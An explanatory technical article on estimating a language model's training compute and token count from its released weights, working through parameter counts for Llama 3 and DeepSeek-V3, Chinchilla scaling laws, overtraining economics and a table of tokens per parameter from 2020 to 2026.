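# Estimating a Language Model's Training Compute and Token Count from Its Released Weights

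## Weights, tokens and training compute

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. These start out random, and the developer's computers adjust them bit by bit while the model processes an enormous quantity of text. This adjustment is called training, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Many developers publish the final weights for anyone to download but keep most of the training record private. Anyone else who wants to know how much text and computing went into such a model has to estimate this from the released files.

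Outsiders estimate training compute partly to check developers' efficiency claims. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), against 30.84 million for a comparable model from Meta. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) records that some observers doubted the figures. Outsiders also make these estimates because laws have begun to impose duties based on training compute. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10^25 operations.

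### What a weights-only release contains

A weights-only release consists of a model's parameters, configuration and tokenizer, without the training data, training code or logs. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B is a typical case. *Qwen2.5-7B Files*, a page in the documentation of the PaddleNLP software library, lists fourteen files. Four hold the weights and total about 14 gigabytes, and the other ten total about 11 megabytes.

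The weight files contain tensors, which are grids of numbers, each with a name that indicates its place in the model. A 680-byte configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers. The tokenizer files hold the rules for splitting text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The README usually doubles as the model card, which the *Hub documentation* from Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models, describes as a way to inform users of a model's limitations and biases. Running the model also requires code that interprets these files, because the configuration file does not fully define the computation by itself (*Hugging Face Model Repositories*, 2026). For well-known architectures, that code is freely available.

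The released files don't include a record of training. During training, the developer also had the text the model trained on, the code that ran the job, and logs of its progress. It probably had earlier checkpoints too, which are copies of the parameters saved at regular intervals. It also had the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training software keeps for every parameter to decide how far to move it next. Developers leave out the optimizer state because it isn't needed to use the model, but in common implementations it includes a counter of the training steps taken, which would be useful for the estimate.

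Even the training code would not be enough to reconstruct a training run. The developers of one 120-billion-parameter model made a weights-only release and published their training code separately. Their paper, *Reversible Foundations* (2026), distinguishes both from internal evidence, meaning saved logs, checkpoints and session records. According to the paper, only internal evidence establishes how the released checkpoints were produced in more detail than the code can express. The code can show what a run was supposed to do, but not whether somebody stopped it early or restarted it.

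Some developers publish nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents the Swiss Apertus project's 2026 release, which includes major intermediate checkpoints, the full training code and an auditable list of every training dataset. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as other families that release data, code and checkpoints along with the weights. They define an "open-weight" model as one released with complete weights, the tokenizer, a description of the architecture and enough code to run it, so developers can meet the definition without disclosing how they trained the model.

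*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and classed 27 of them as open-weight. Of those 27, 23 documented the size of the pretraining data, but none gave access to training code or to data that an outsider could reproduce. That last result follows partly from the classification, since access to code and data helped decide which releases counted as merely open-weight. Only two of all 41 met the audit's requirement for reporting the compute of the final training run, though some others gave partial figures, such as GPU-hours with too little explanation of the method. Most open-weight models therefore have a published token count, usually in a technical report, but outsiders have to trust the developer's figure. Others have no published count. For example, the comparison in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for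 OpenAI's gpt-oss but no token count.

### Steps, loss and epochs

In each training step, the software takes a batch of text, has the model predict every token from the tokens before it, and computes the loss, which is the average prediction error per token. The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. This is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The software then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

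The number of tokens processed, D, is the number of training steps times the number of tokens in a batch. D can be much larger than the amount of text the developer collected. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained their models by default for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 131 billion tokens. Their corpus held only about 22 billion tokens after they set aside a test portion, so a run with those settings on the full corpus would go through it almost six times. Each full pass is called an epoch, and the 22 billion are the corpus's unique tokens.

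The symbol D can be confusing because Kaplan and colleagues use it for dataset size and write the compute formula with batch size and steps instead. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses D for the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. This is the right count for estimating compute, because processing a sentence takes as much computation the sixth time as the first.

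Developers also divide training into stages. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model learns at massive scale from a simple task such as next-word prediction. Post-training is any training outside that stage, and it teaches the model to follow instructions, match human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. Pretraining used to take nearly all the compute. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use the model, which makes a pretraining token count a less complete guide than it was a few years ago.

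### Six operations per parameter per token

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. Kaplan and colleagues derived the six as follows. To make a prediction, the model runs a forward pass, in which each parameter multiplies some incoming number and the computer adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter for each token. To learn from the prediction, the software runs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed. For every matrix multiplication on the way forward the backward pass needs roughly two, one to find the adjustment to the parameters and one to hand the error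 back to the layer before. So it costs about four operations per parameter, and two plus four is six.

Training a model with one billion parameters takes 2 billion floating-point operations per token for the forward pass and 4 billion for the backward pass, or 6 billion in total. Training it on 100 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Doubling either the number of parameters or the number of tokens doubles the total.

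For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25. This match is weak evidence for the formula, because Meta may well have used it to get its number. The first Apertus model with 70 billion parameters is a better test. *Apertus* (2025) deliberately avoids the formula and adds up the operations of each part of the network, which gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, about 7 percent less, for the roughly 15 trillion tokens that *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists for the model.

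The gap can be wider. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, measured about 8.32 operations per parameter per token in its own runs, mostly because the training software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. This kind of choice changes the compute used but not the model's arithmetic, so an outsider could not detect it from the weights. The released files do allow a much more exact count of the operations the architecture itself requires than the estimate of six per parameter per token.

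A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters, those that process any one token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that applies the formula to a range of open models, estimates that training Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters by mistake would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times the correct estimate and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

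With that correction made, anyone with the weight files can count N, but D is unknown and varies widely between models of the same size. The *UberWeb* comparison includes three models with 8 billion parameters. DatologyAI trained one on 1 trillion tokens, Meta trained a Llama model on 15 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion. Their estimated training compute is 4.8 × 10^22, 7.2 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, a 36-fold range. Because C is proportional to D, an outsider's uncertainty about D carries over in full to C, and the difference between six operations and eight hardly matters by comparison.

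Training compute can also be estimated without D if the hardware is known. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes how that research organisation fills in its database of AI models, multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. But a weights-only release doesn't contain those numbers either, so they also come from the developer.

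### Three questions about one model

Discussions of how much it took to train a model often confuse the tokens processed, the compute of the final run, and the compute of the whole project. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example for separating the three because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has some information on each.

How many tokens did the model process? DeepSeek gives 14.8 trillion for pretraining.

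DeepSeek reports that the final run, counting every stage of training that produced the released weights, used 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. For pretraining alone, the formula gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The often-cited cost of 5.576 million dollars is the total GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour.

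DeepSeek doesn't disclose how much compute the whole V3 project used. It says its figures cover only the official training and exclude earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that remove or change one component to see what it contributes. The reported $5.576 million therefore leaves out part of the cost of developing V3.

The difference is probably large. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research compute with what the final runs of their released models would have cost. The final runs came to 9.6 percent of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. These are shares of money, estimated with wide margins of error. The final runs' share of operations may be higher, since experiments tend to leave processors idle more of the time. By these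 estimates, the companies spent about four to ten times as much on research compute as on the final runs.

With an estimate of D, 6ND gives approximate pretraining compute, and adding an allowance for post-training gives an estimate for the final run. No comparable formula converts compute for the final run into compute for the whole project. Runs that the developer abandoned contributed nothing to the released parameters, so the weights can support only a lower bound on the project's total compute.

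## What the released files state exactly

The released files give N, the parameter count in the formula 6ND, exactly. Every tensor in the weight files has a shape, such as 8,192 by 28,672, and multiplying its dimensions gives the number of parameters it holds. Adding these up across all tensors gives N. The configuration file lists most of the same dimensions, so N can be calculated before downloading the weights. When DeepSeek-V3 appeared online with no model card or announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) was able to report on Christmas Day that it had 685 billion parameters, 687.9 gigabytes of files, and 256 experts, of which each token uses 8.

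### Counting a dense model

Llama 3 70B is a dense model, meaning that every layer processes every token with all of its parameters. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can generate text, lists the model's dimensions as 80 layers, a width of 8,192 (how many numbers represent each token), 64 attention heads, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head, and a feed-forward width of 28,672.

The parameter count starts with the embedding table, which has one row of 8,192 numbers for each vocabulary entry. Llama 3 has about 128,000 entries, so the table has 1.05 billion parameters.

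Each layer then has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention lets the model use earlier tokens when processing the current one. The model computes a query for the current token, compares it with a key for each earlier token, and gives more weight to the values of tokens whose keys match well. The query matrix turns 8,192 numbers into 64 heads of 128, also 8,192 in total, so it has 67.1 million parameters. The keys and values have only 8 heads each, which groups of query heads share, so their matrices are 8,192 by 1,024 and have 8.4 million parameters each. A fourth matrix, the same size as the query matrix, combines the results. The four matrices have 151.0 million parameters in total.

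The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It has three matrices of 8,192 by 28,672, or 704.6 million parameters in total. The tensor names show that there are three matrices rather than two, which can't be determined from the dimensions alone.

One layer therefore has 855.6 million parameters, and 80 layers have 68.45 billion. The output layer, which turns the final 8,192 numbers into a score for every vocabulary entry, adds another 1.05 billion, and the normalization vectors add about a million. The total, including the input embedding table, is 70.55 billion. The same steps give 405.8 billion for the largest Llama 3 model.

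Some models use a single table for both the embedding and the output layer. A field in the configuration file records this, and the parameter count should include the shared table only once.

### Counting DeepSeek-V3

The configuration file that DeepSeek published for V3 gives a width of 7,168, 61 layers and a vocabulary of 129,280. Its attention has more pieces than Llama's because DeepSeek compresses the queries, keys and values through narrow intermediate steps. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the shapes of the matrices, and the configuration file supplies the numbers:

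- compressing the queries: 7,168 × 1,536, or 11.0 million parameters
- expanding them into 128 heads of 192 numbers: 1,536 × 24,576, or 37.7 million
- compressing the keys and values, with 64 extra numbers for position: 7,168 × 576, or 4.1 million
- expanding the keys and values: 512 × 32,768, or 16.8 million
- combining the heads: 16,384 × 7,168, or 117.4 million

That is 187.1 million parameters per layer. The first three layers have an ordinary feed-forward part with a width of 18,432 and 396.4 million parameters. Each of the other 58 layers has 257 smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, each with a width of 2,048 and 44.0 million parameters. Every token passes through one shared expert. A router, a matrix of 1.8 million parameters, scores the other 256 for each token and picks 8. The nine experts a token uses in each of these layers have exactly as many parameters as the ordinary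 feed-forward part, because nine times 2,048 is 18,432.

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | All parameters (billions) | Active for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.9 | lookup only |
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward, 3 layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Experts, 58 layers | 656.5 | 23.0 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output layer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

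Both totals agree with the 671 billion and 37 billion parameters that DeepSeek reports. The active count is precise enough for choosing between DeepSeek's two published figures. One version of its guide to the weight files gives 36.6 billion active parameters, counting the output layer but not the embedding table, and another gives 36.7 billion, counting both. The tensor shapes give about 37.6 billion when both are counted, so only the 36.6 billion figure matches its description.

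The 685 billion that Willison saw is also correct, but it includes more than the main model. DeepSeek says the files also hold 14 billion parameters' worth of weights for a multi-token prediction module, an extra layer that learns to predict the token after the next one. The module has about 11.5 billion parameters of its own, and second copies of the embedding table and output layer would account for most of the rest of the 14 billion.

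### From parameters to operations per token

Each matrix entry takes two operations per token on the forward pass and six in training, as Kaplan and colleagues showed. The embedding table is an exception because looking up a row involves no arithmetic, so Epoch AI assigns it zero operations on the forward pass. Without the table, Llama 3 70B uses 139 billion operations per token to make a prediction and 417 billion to train on it. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 73 billion and 220 billion, roughly half as many, although it has almost ten times as many parameters.

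These figures omit the comparisons between tokens, which involve no parameters. Epoch AI's formula gives 2 × L × (key size + value size) operations per token for each attention head, where L is the sequence length. For Llama 3 70B, this totals about 2.6 million × L across the whole model. Sequences of 4,096 tokens add 11 billion operations to the forward pass, or 8 percent. Sequences of 131,072 tokens add 344 billion, about two and a half times as many as all the matrices require. Software that skips the unneeded comparisons with later tokens can avoid up to half of these added operations.

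The extra compute is larger for DeepSeek-V3 because the combined width of its 128 heads exceeds the model's width. At 4,096 tokens, the sequence length DeepSeek used in pretraining, the comparisons add 14 to 28 percent, depending on how many of them the software skips.

DeepSeek's records allow a rough test of the count above. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 for 1,000 steps on sequences of 32K tokens in batches of 1,920, and for another 1,000 on sequences of 128K tokens in batches of 480. These steps used about 126 billion tokens, under 1 percent as many as pretraining, but took 4.5 percent as many GPU-hours. Each token took about 5.3 times as much GPU time as in pretraining. That count predicts a ratio between 3.3 and 5.2, while 6ND predicts no difference. Some of the extra time could come from chips running less efficiently on long sequences.

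Sparse attention compares each token with only a limited number of earlier ones, so the compute per token stops growing with the full length of the sequence and 6ND becomes more accurate for long texts. However, a developer can switch to sparse attention late in training, and the released configuration would show an outsider only the final setup.

Multi-token prediction adds a smaller amount of compute. DeepSeek's module has about 1.5 billion active parameters, counting its second use of the output layer, so it adds roughly 4 percent. But the main model runs without the module. If a developer left it out of the release, the files would contain no evidence of the compute it added.

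With both additions, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining comes to between 3.9 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 from the simple formula. That difference hardly matters in a study such as *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses the 6ND approximation and covers models spanning more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, but it could matter for a model just under a legal limit. Using total instead of active parameters, as in the Trinity Large example, would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, an overestimate by a factor of about 18.

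### Settings that are in the files and settings that aren't

The configuration file has to contain the settings a computer needs to run the model, including the number of experts, how many each token uses, and the number of rows in the vocabulary table. The table often has slightly more rows than the vocabulary has tokens, because developers pad it to a multiple that hardware handles efficiently. DeepSeek-V3's table has 129,280 rows, a multiple of 128, while the technical report describes a vocabulary of 128K tokens. The tokenizer files show how many rows correspond to real tokens.

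Running a model doesn't require the batch size, the learning rate or the number of training steps, so the configuration file omits them. DeepSeek's report gives them. The batch size rose from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences early in pretraining, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rose to 2.2 × 10^-4 before falling in stages. These settings don't affect tensor shapes. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V3*, a documentation page for its training software, includes an example recipe for the same architecture with 500,000 steps of 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens. That is 8.4 trillion tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion, but the resulting model's configuration file would list the same dimensions.

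A few fields look like training records but are unreliable. DeepSeek-V3's configuration file gives 0.02 as the standard deviation of the random initial parameters, but the technical report gives 0.006. Programmers often copy such values from a template, and errors in them break nothing because running a finished model never uses them. The same file gives a maximum length of 163,840 tokens, although DeepSeek trained on sequences of at most 128K. It does record the 4,096-token pretraining length, but only because the software needs that number to adjust the model for longer texts.

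The released files show the precision of the stored weights, meaning the number of bits used for each number, but not necessarily the precision used in training. Willison's figures come to almost exactly one byte per parameter, which implies that DeepSeek stored most of the weights in 8 bits. One field in the configuration file confirms this, though another lists a 16-bit format. In training, DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in 8 bits but kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which it didn't release. Another developer could train entirely in 16 bits, round the weights to 8 bits at the end and publish files of the same size.

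Precision doesn't affect the 6ND estimate, since Epoch AI counts an operation the same way whatever its precision. It does affect estimates based on hardware, because chips run faster at lower precision. According to DeepSeek, switching from 16 to 8 bits doubles the speed in theory.

### Quantized, pruned, merged and inherited models

For some releases, the files give the right size for the finished model and a misleading picture of its training.

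Quantizing a model means rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it takes less memory. A compressed version of DeepSeek-V3 on Hugging Face stores the feed-forward weights in 4 bits and much of the attention in 8. Its configuration file lists the same layers, widths and experts as the original, so it still has 671 billion parameters. The file also lists a 16-bit format, and estimating the parameter count from that format and the disk space would give a number several times too small. The precision used in training can't be inferred from the rounded weights either. Precision can differ even between a developer's own releases. According to the documentation of vLLM, a program for running models, DeepSeek stores the experts of V4-Flash in 4 bits and those of V4-Flash-Base in 8.

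Pruning removes parts of a trained model. If someone deleted half the layers of Llama 3 70B and trained the rest on another 100 billion tokens to repair the damage, the new files would contain 36.3 billion parameters, and the formula would give about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for the additional training. Training the original model took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP if Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, as it did for other Llama 3 models. Another kind of pruning sets individual weights to zero but leaves the tensors at full size, so the parameter count includes weights that no longer do anything, although training them did use compute.

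Merging combines several trained models without further training. The simplest method averages the weights of several variants of one model. The result has the same shape as each variant, so the files don't show how many training runs went into it. Another method stacks layers from different models. Stacking a total of 120 layers from two variants of Llama 3 70B would produce a model with 105 billion parameters that was never trained at that size, so multiplying its parameter count by a token count would not give the compute of any actual training run.

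The most common case is a model that started from another model's weights. Further training leaves every shape unchanged, so DeepSeek lists V3-Base and the post-trained V3 at the same 685 billion parameters. Any sign of the parent is usually outside the weight files. When a Hugging Face user uploaded DeepSeek's files under the name astrox, the message attached to a change in the repository recorded that the model was a duplicate of DeepSeek-V3. A developer who puts the same weights in a new repository need not include such a message. When a developer builds on a pretrained base model, Epoch AI's database adds the base model's compute to the total, but an outsider can do this only after learning that a base model was used.

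## Why parameter count no longer implies a token count

The released files give the parameter count N exactly but do not include D, the number of tokens processed in training. For a short time after 2022, an outsider could reasonably estimate D as 20N, because researchers had worked out how many tokens suit a model of a given size and developers had good reason to follow their advice. Developers have since found reasons to train differently, and the same estimate can now be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

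### Where the 20-to-1 rule came from

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must divide it between parameters and tokens. Because compute is about 6ND, a model with twice as many parameters can be trained on only half as many tokens. A model with too few parameters can't capture the patterns in its data, and a model trained on too few tokens doesn't learn good values for its parameters. The loss is lowest at a split between these extremes, which researchers call compute-optimal.

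Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most additional compute should go into model size. On their advice, a developer with ten times the compute would build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Several developers took a similar approach and built very large models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists some of them. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens (1.7 tokens per parameter), DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens (1.1 per parameter), and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and processed 270 billion tokens (0.5 per parameter).

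Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the best split in three ways:

- **Varying the length of training.** They trained each model size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. For each amount of compute, they then found the run with the lowest loss and noted its size and token count.
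- **Fixing the compute.** They set nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, with whatever number of tokens used up the budget. The loss traced a valley as size increased, and the bottom of the valley gave the best size for that budget.
- **Fitting a formula.** They fitted a scaling law to the results of all these runs and calculated the best split from it.

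In the first two analyses, parameters and tokens each grew roughly with the square root of compute, so a developer who doubled one should double the other. In the third analysis, a fitted formula, tokens grew slightly faster than parameters. All three results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues, whose exponents were 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule. Developers lower the learning rate during a run, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, about 130 billion tokens long, so the losses they recorded partway through were higher than those a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, mostly above 500 million parameters, whereas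 many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million.

They then tested the result at full scale by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). On MMLU, a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Ho and colleagues calculate that switching to the new split between parameters and tokens cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

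Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which matches the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If D is 20N, the training compute of 6ND becomes 120N², which depends only on the parameter count. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this comes to 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who used this shortcut assumed that the developer wanted the lowest loss for its training budget and that 20 was the right ratio for its data and architecture.

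Even the ratio of tokens to parameters was never very firm. When Hoffmann and colleagues varied the length of training, they got 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for every size from 400 million to 10 trillion. But their fitted formula gives 27 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 41 for 10 billion and 69 for 175 billion, which raises the estimate for the largest of these from 3.7 trillion tokens to 12 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the study, disputes the confidence intervals reported for the formula.

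The rule of 20 tokens per parameter can fail even when a developer aims for compute-optimal training. Meta ran its own scaling experiments for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest model, as approximately compute-optimal for Meta's compute budget. Meta trained that model on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. The rule gives 8.1 trillion, about half the true number.

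### The economics of overtraining

A larger problem with the rule is that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the loss for a given training budget. Developers also pay to run the finished model, and that cost grows with its size. A smaller model can match a larger one if it trains on enough additional tokens. This is called overtraining and is unrelated to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training data and does worse on new text.

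Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the cost of use to the calculation. They count six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token the finished model reads or writes, and look for the cheapest way to reach a given loss. In one of their examples, a developer plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for its users. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer would reach the same loss. The scaling law they use gives these figures:

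| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.58 trillion | 1.24 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 44 | 178 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^22 |
| Compute for 2 trillion tokens of use (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^22 |

The smaller model takes about 16 percent more compute to train but 17 percent less in total, counting both training and use. Its savings in use offset the extra training compute after users have sent and received about 600 billion tokens. If little use is expected, the larger model would be the better choice.

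The savings are greater in money than in operations because chips run far below peak speed when generating text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 1 percent of peak speed when generating text and 50 percent when training. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and serve 17.5 billion user requests, their cheapest option is an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 tokens per parameter. It costs 58 percent less overall than the compute-optimal model.

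A developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't pay most of the cost of running the model, but it still wants people to choose it. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter article on the release, quotes Meta's reasoning that larger models can match smaller ones with less training compute, but that people generally prefer smaller ones because they are much more efficient to run. Small models also fit on cheaper hardware.

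The best number of training tokens for a given parameter count depends on how much the developer expects the model to be used, and this forecast isn't in the weights. Two developers with the same data, chips and 8-billion-parameter architecture could have good reasons to choose token counts that differ tenfold.

### How far overtraining can go

If extra tokens stopped helping at some ratio of tokens to parameters, an outsider could at least set an upper limit on D. Researchers have looked for such a ratio, mainly in small models.

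Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, and they measured how quickly the part above the floor shrinks as compute grows. At any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, each doubling of compute reduced that part by about the same percentage. The percentage was nearly the same for heavily overtrained models as for models at 20 tokens per parameter, although overtrained models had a higher loss for the same compute. The team also used experiments with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

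Sardana and colleagues went further, training 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout, but only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, reached 10,000. The 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model was trained only at 20. They also found that a scaling law fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimates the benefit of much longer training. Gadre and colleagues included an overtrained model when fitting their formula, which may partly explain why their predictions were accurate.

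Overtraining might have another kind of limit, because it can make fine-tuning in post-training less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of instruction training to saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Before instruction training, checkpoints with more pretraining were always better. Afterwards, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and was roughly level with one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

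Their explanation is that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any change. They added random noise of a fixed size to small models that had trained for different lengths, and the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. The gains from more pretraining outweigh this fragility at first, but not later. The noise experiments also addressed a weakness of the OLMo comparison, in which the checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in tokens.

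This doesn't give an outsider a usable upper limit on D. Springer and colleagues saw the decline in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, but found none in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion. Where the decline starts also depends on how strongly the later training changes the model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the effect to the shrinking learning rate late in pretraining, which leaves the model in a region where small changes to the parameters alter the loss sharply. In the paper's tests on four 1-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning with a low learning rate did less damage. If this explanation is right, a developer can reduce the harm by changing its learning-rate schedules, without using fewer tokens. A released model's fragility would then be a poor guide to D, because it would partly reflect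 the learning rate.

### Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 8B is the clearest case of the rule failing. The model has 8 billion parameters, so the rule predicts 160 billion training tokens. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion, some 94 times as many. The compute estimate changes by the same factor:

- with the rule: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.6 × 10^11) ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP
- with Meta's figure: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

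Published accounts often give a smaller multiple of the Chinchilla-optimal token count. In its announcement, Meta puts that count at about 200 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, or 25 per parameter. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's figure of 75 times, which Willison relays in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, is consistent with that baseline.

By the 6ND estimate, Llama 3 8B took more compute to pretrain than Chinchilla, a model almost nine times its size. Under the rule, the same compute would have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta evidently thought it worthwhile to train a smaller model on more tokens. It reported that its 8B and 70B models were both still improving at 15 trillion tokens, with each doubling of the token count adding roughly the same gain.

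Meta's earlier models show how little a model's size constrains the number of tokens it is trained on. According to Sardana and colleagues, Meta trained the first LLaMA 7B on 1 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion later that year, though *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. Llama 3 8B followed in 2024 with 15 trillion. Someone who saw only the three parameter counts would have estimated nearly the same training compute for each model.

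### Tokens per parameter from 2020 to 2026

The table below uses each model's nominal size. It includes GPT-3 and Chinchilla for comparison, although their developers never released the weights. The token counts are the developers' declared figures, some of them taken from other publications. The table has fewer recent models partly because some were released without a token total. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, found none for Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash or MiniCPM5-2B.

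| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Source for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020, closed) | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Chinchilla (2022, closed) | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 20 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 7 | 1.0 | 143 | 143 | Sardana and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 | 1.8 | 257 | 257 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
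| OLMo-1B (2024) | 1 | 3 | about 3,000 | about 3,000 | Springer and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 1,875 | Meta |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 | 15 | 214 | 214 | Meta |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 39 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 (37 active) | 14.8 | 22 | 400 | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8 | 36 | 4,500 | 4,500 | *UberWeb* |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 | 15 | 214 | 214 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
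| Trinity Large (2026) | 400 (13 active) | 17 | 43 | 1,300 | *UberWeb* |

Among the open models, the ratio of tokens to total parameters ranges from 22 to 4,500. Token counts vary much less from 2024 onwards.

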